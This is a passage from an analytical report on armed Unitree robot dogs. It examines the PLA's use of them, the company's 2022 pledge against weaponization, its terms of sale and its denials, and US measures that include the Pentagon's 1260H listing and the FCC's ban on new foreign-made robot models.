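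Sun thinks Unitree's dealings with the state and universities together make it part of the military supply system, though each makes commercial sense for the company. China's industry ministry named Unitree a "Little Giant", a title for promising specialised firms that brings tax breaks, cheaper finance and better access to public buyers. In January 2025 the city of Hangzhou chose it as one of its "six little dragons", a group of favoured technology companies. Unitree received about $10.6 million in tax incentives in the first nine months of 2025. It sold to universities, some of which do defence research. In November 2025 the ministry made Wang Xingxing a vice chair of the national humanoid robot standards committee, whose members include defence institutes.

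This would explain how the company's denials and the PLA's footage could both be true. It also suggests Unitree would have good reasons not to protest loudly when its robots appeared with rifles, because the state that armed them also helps fund its growth.

But the PLA showed the armed B1 in May 2024, before Hangzhou's selection, the 2025 tax incentives that Sun cites and Wang's committee seat, so those events cannot explain how the army got the robot. The university sales began early enough, but Kharon could not find a transfer from the universities to the PLA.

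The M-81, the Marines' goat and the Thermonator show that a Unitree robot can be armed without a system like China's. The House committee's letter cites US Army waivers for buying Unitree robots in 2023 and 2024. The PLA could also have bought its robots, so the fact that it has a few is not evidence for Sun's theory in particular.

Sun's argument from the company's share prospectus is weaker still. Sun found no reference to the military in it and writes that "the absence is itself the evidence". A company with no military business would also leave the military out of its prospectus, so the omission does not help show whether Unitree has any.

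Sun's theory would be stronger as a prediction about large orders. An army can buy a few robots at retail for a demonstration, but if it wants thousands, it needs a steady manufacturer, spare parts and technical support. Sun would have a strong case if Unitree began to provide those under pressure from incentives alone, but the published evidence does not show that this has happened.

### Value in combat

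The most favourable assessment of the Golden Dragon robots came from an unnamed military expert in Global Times, a state-owned newspaper. The expert reasoned that armies do not usually bring new equipment to joint exercises, so the robots must have reached "a certain level of technical maturity". But joint exercises are also good opportunities for publicity. A year later, analysts told Kharon that robot dogs like Unitree's probably had limited battlefield use for the time being.

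Singleton and colleagues are more concerned about where the technology is going. They expect robot dogs to scout ahead of infantry, clear obstacles and carry supplies, and they consider an invasion of Taiwan the most plausible test. China could lose many soldiers in the first days of landing troops and fighting through cities. If machines took the most dangerous jobs, commanders might accept heavier losses and press on. Singleton and colleagues reject the idea that the robots are propaganda props, but much of their evidence comes from Chinese reporting and training footage. These sources are better evidence of what the PLA wants to be able to do than of what it can do.

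The building assault in Cambodia is probably close to a realistic use. The robot had a short distance to cover, its operator was nearby, and it went first into a room where a soldier might have been shot. If the B1 can match the Go2's two to four hours of battery life while carrying a rifle, that would be plenty. The robot would be much less useful on a long patrol, and none of the exercises tested what happens when an enemy jams the radio link or shoots back.

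Younten sees a particular advantage in the Himalayas, where thin air makes Chinese soldiers ill and robots could do some of their work. But Younten also cites research showing that many ordinary PLA units lack the confidence and technical skill to use autonomous systems in the field. Cost also matters, because an army can afford to lose a Go2 sent to check a doorway, but the B1 that carried the rifle in Cambodia costs many times more.

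## What Unitree has promised, and how Washington has reacted

### The 2022 pledge

On 6 October 2022, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published the open letter *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. Open Robotics (2022) lists Unitree as a co-author, so the company helped write the letter. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprints the full text and notes that some of the signatories' robots had appeared in that year's gun videos.

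The signatories made four promises:

- They would not weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them.
- They would not support anyone else in doing so.
- "When possible", they would carefully review what customers intended to do with the robots.
- They would explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

The letter creates no monitoring body, reporting duty or penalty, so a signatory that broke its word would risk only its reputation. The signatories conceded that their commitment was not enough and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse.

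The third promise matters most for Unitree, and the words "when possible" give the company a lot of discretion. According to its draft prospectus of May 2026, Unitree had 516 employees at the end of 2025 and had sold more than 33,000 robot dogs in three years, both directly and through distributors. It could not have questioned every buyer of a $1,600 robot, but it could have questioned the conspicuous ones, such as Throwflame, or asked its distributors about them. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites an October 2023 press release announcing Unitree's exclusive partnership with a firm called Drones Plus to distribute its robots across North America.

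The signatories also wrote that they were not "taking issue with existing technologies that nations and their government agencies use" for defence and law enforcement. "Existing technologies" could mean only the missiles, drones and other weapons that armies already had. It could also include armed robot dogs, since an American one had appeared at a trade show with a rifle a year earlier. Unitree's promise not to support weaponization holds under either reading, but under the second the company would have no duty to object when an army armed a robot it had bought elsewhere.

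The pledge binds the makers, not their customers, so the PLA's rifle-carrying robots do not prove that Unitree broke it. Showing a breach would require evidence that Unitree helped, or that it could have checked a buyer and chose not to. There is no good evidence that Unitree helped. It is harder to rule out that it chose not to check a buyer, because it has not published how it reviews customers. The Register's August 2022 complaint that Unitree did not seem to vet buyers properly therefore still stands after the pledge.

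A voluntary letter gives a company no protection against its own government. Kharon questioned whether a Chinese company can keep up a public stance against military use while Beijing is pushing civilian technology towards the army.

### The small print

Unitree could have turned the pledge into a condition of sale. It has gone only a small part of the way.

The disclaimer for robot dogs in Unitree's web shop prohibits unauthorized modification. Users must also promise not to use the product for terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or "any other military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests". The disclaimer does not specify which country's national security is meant. The PLA's robots do not clearly violate this clause, because a Chinese army exercise is unlikely to jeopardize China's security. Neither does the Thermonator, because selling a flamethrower to private customers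 is not a military purpose. Both might violate the ban on modification, if strapping something to the robot's back counts as modifying it. Unitree reserves the final right to interpret the document, so it could declare that mounting any weapon is forbidden.

Users lose very little by breaking these rules. Under the disclaimer, Unitree takes no responsibility for damage caused by modifications. Unauthorized modification also voids the warranty under the company's *Terms & Policies*, which do not mention weapons. An army can easily do without that warranty, since the robot costs less than many of its radios.

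The disclaimer does threaten some buyers with loss of service, but over sanctions. Buyers promise that they are not under sanctions or trade restrictions by any country, and are warned that otherwise they may be unable to register the robot or use its functions. Read literally, this would exclude Harbin Institute of Technology, a Unitree customer that the US put on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2020. The disclaimer is undated and may have been written after the university's purchases.

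Unitree uses even milder language in the manual for the two cheaper versions of the Go2. It describes the product as a civilian robot and "kindly" requests that users refrain from dangerous modifications, but states no consequence for ignoring the request.

None of these documents mentions a technical block against weapons, although the pledge included a promise to explore one. A reliable block would be hard to build, because a robot can detect extra weight on its back but cannot easily tell a rifle from a laser scanner. Switching off a misused robot remotely would be more practical.

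Unitree may already have had the means for that. In March 2025, security researchers reported that the Go1 came with an undocumented remote-access service called CloudSail. The House Select Committee on the CCP says the service was on by default and connected the robots to Unitree's servers in China. The researchers identified 1,900 connected robots. The committee was worried about spying, but the finding also bears on Unitree's statement to the South China Morning Post in August 2022 that it could not trace the Go1 at the Russian arms fair. If that robot had ever been online, the service would probably have had some record of it, though the record might not have included the owner's name. If it had never been online, there would have been no record.

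Boston Dynamics is much stricter. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), in the version of December 2025, prohibits using the robot to intentionally harm or intimidate a person or animal, "as a weapon, or to enable any weapon". A customer who does so loses the warranty and the protection of a cap on damages that otherwise covers both sides. The software licence also ends automatically, and Boston Dynamics may disable some or all of the robot's functions. American police forces must publish a policy on using Spot that covers weaponization, among other things, before the first robot arrives.

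These terms have limits too. Boston Dynamics has to find out about the weapon first, and under the contract it "may" disable the robot but doesn't have to. Customers who pay around $74,000 each are also far easier to keep track of.

Boston Dynamics' *An ethical approach to mobile robots in our communities* commits the company to working with police departments and "military or government agencies charged with keeping the public safe". Its rule covers what the robot does, whoever owns it, whereas Unitree's public statements are mostly about who the customer is. Unitree's terms also contain no general rule against weapons, so neither the statements nor the terms cover a civilian who mounts a flamethrower on a Go2.

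### Denials since 2024

In May 2024, after the Cambodian exercise, Unitree denied selling to China's military. That August its marketing manager, Duke Huang, said the company could not control who bought its robots and was considering how to prohibit military use.

The first half of that is true of resale but much less true of Unitree's own sales. The second half implies that Unitree did not think its existing terms prohibited military use, since it was still considering how to do so almost two years after it signed the pledge. The disclaimer's odd clause about national security may have resulted from that thinking or may predate it.

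A year later, in an August 2025 statement quoted by Sun, Unitree shifted its emphasis to who had modified the robots. It said it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the militarized modifications. Of all the company's claims, the one about third parties fits the public evidence best. Every known builder of an armed Unitree robot is someone other than Unitree, and nobody has shown that its staff helped with a weapon. But the statement leaves open whether Unitree knew where the robots were going.

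Unitree has since also denied doing business with military-affiliated parties. This denial is harder to accept than its other statements because the company has sold to universities licensed for classified defence research.

China's secrecy rules of March 2025 may keep Unitree from revealing what it knows about the PLA's use of its robots. This could explain why the company sometimes says nothing, such as when it did not answer the German broadcaster DW, which was checking an AI-generated video of a supposed exercise. The rules do not explain what Unitree said in 2024, before they existed. Its denials after March 2025 were also at least partly a choice, because it could have declined to comment.

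Unitree's filings gave investors no more detail than the company had given journalists. Sun found that the March 2026 prospectus did not mention the military, and the business overview in the 25 May draft lists research, industrial inspection, emergency rescue and service work as uses for robot dogs. The draft says that sales could suffer if the US put Unitree on a list restricting purchases or technology exports. Overseas customers had provided more than 40% of revenue in each of the previous three years. The draft presents such a listing only as a possibility, although the Pentagon had briefly put Unitree on such a list three months earlier.

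### Congress takes notice

The House of Representatives responded to the Cambodian footage within weeks. In June 2024 it added an amendment to its annual defence bill requiring the Pentagon to assess "the threat of rifle-toting robot dogs used by China". Shane (2024) reported in *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* that no member objected, but that the amendment still had to survive negotiations with the Senate. Even as law, it would have required only a study and would not have restricted anyone from buying or selling robots.

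The letter that the House Select Committee on the CCP sent on 6 May 2025 was much more ambitious. Its 24 signatories, from both parties, asked three agencies to investigate Unitree and to consider three separate measures:

- The Defense Department could put it on the 1260H list of "Chinese military companies".
- The Commerce Department could put it on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to a company.
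- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could put it on the Covered List, which bars new equipment from the authorization it needs for sale.

The letter devotes one sentence to the armed robot in Cambodia and more space to state funding, university customers and data. The committee was alarmed that Unitree robots were in use in American police forces, prisons and defence installations and might send information to China. It reported that one vendor planned to put 100 of them into a state prison system and eventually install 1,000.

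Some of these concerns are well founded. CloudSail was a real security hole, which is reason enough to want Unitree's robots out of a prison, whether or not the company works for the PLA. The military evidence is more uneven. The committee cites a Chinese blog post for its claim that the B2, a newer industrial robot dog, can carry 240 kg, twelve times what Unitree recommends for a walking B1. It also claims that Unitree sold robots to Beihang University, but the title of the tender notice it cites refers to force-feedback gloves.

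On 17 March 2026, a House Homeland Security hearing examined Chinese robotics. According to Sun, the witnesses' proposals included banning federal purchases of Chinese robots and auditing those already in use. A witness from Boston Dynamics warned that China had dozens of companies like Unitree. Boston Dynamics had signed the 2022 pledge alongside Unitree, and would gain from a ban on its cheapest competitor.

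### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon published a 1260H list that included Unitree in February 2026 but quickly withdrew it, and Kharon described the company as "briefly listed". On 8 June the Pentagon issued the list again and left it in place. It named 188 companies, including Unitree, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*).

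The Pentagon said it listed Unitree because the company is a "contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base", as quoted by Martina. The legal test for this, in section 1260H, covers much more than supplying the army. A company can qualify through affiliation with China's industry ministry, or by being based in a military-civil fusion zone. Unitree holds a title from that ministry, and the House committee describes the Hangzhou district where it is headquartered as a military-civil fusion hub. The Pentagon could therefore list Unitree without showing that it had sold any robots to the PLA, so the listing should not count as independent proof that it did.

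The designation also has a narrower practical effect than its name suggests. Martina notes that it falls short of a sanction but limits the US military's future use of Unitree's technology. A separate provision, section 805 of the defence act for fiscal year 2024, bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with companies on the list from 30 June 2026 and, with some exceptions, from buying their products through other sellers from 30 June 2027. The second date matters more for Unitree because its robots are easy to buy from resellers. After that date, Marines who wanted another "robotic goat" would probably have to find a different make. Private buyers, universities and police forces can still buy Unitree's robots, and the list does not restrict the PLA.

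Beijing called the expanded list "discriminatory", and some of the named companies threatened to sue, according to The National's *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations* (2026). There is no report that Unitree has done so. It did not reply when Reuters asked for comment in August.

Unitree would have some chance of success if it challenged its listing. Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit* reports that a federal appeals court in Washington partly overturned a ruling for the Pentagon against a listed drone maker, because the Pentagon had not publicly stated its rationale. Other listed companies could try the same argument. A win might only require the Pentagon to explain its decision better, and that explanation might reflect badly on Unitree.

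### The FCC's ban on new models

The FCC added foreign-made advanced robots, along with power inverters, to the Covered List on 28 July 2026, two weeks before Unitree's shares were due to go on sale to investors. New models made outside the US will in principle not get the authorization they need for the American market, according to Ma (2026), in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*.

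This went beyond the House committee's request, since it covers a whole class of product regardless of what Unitree did. On its face, it would also cover a new robot dog built in Switzerland by ANYbotics, another signatory of the pledge. Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) nevertheless described China as the target, and Beijing accused Washington of protectionism. The accusation has some merit, because a rule based on where a robot was made will protect American manufacturers whether or not the foreign robot is dangerous.

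Scripps News wrote of humanoid robots, so it is unclear whether robot dogs are included. Unitree seems to think they may be. Within three days, it updated its prospectus to warn that future robot models might be unable to enter the US, and Ma does not report any exception for robot dogs. *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers were still working out what the measure would mean for them.

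The ban could become expensive for Unitree within a few years because the company releases new models so often. Chinese analysts quoted by Ma argued that it would also slow American robotics research. Their argument, which appeared in a state newspaper, is self-interested, but the US Army did buy Unitree's research models in 2023 and 2024.

The ban does much less about armed robots, because it does not regulate what an owner mounts on a robot and it leaves existing authorizations in place. Unitree told investors that its main current products could still be sold in the US. If those include the Go2, as seems likely, Throwflame can keep buying the robot it needs for the Thermonator.
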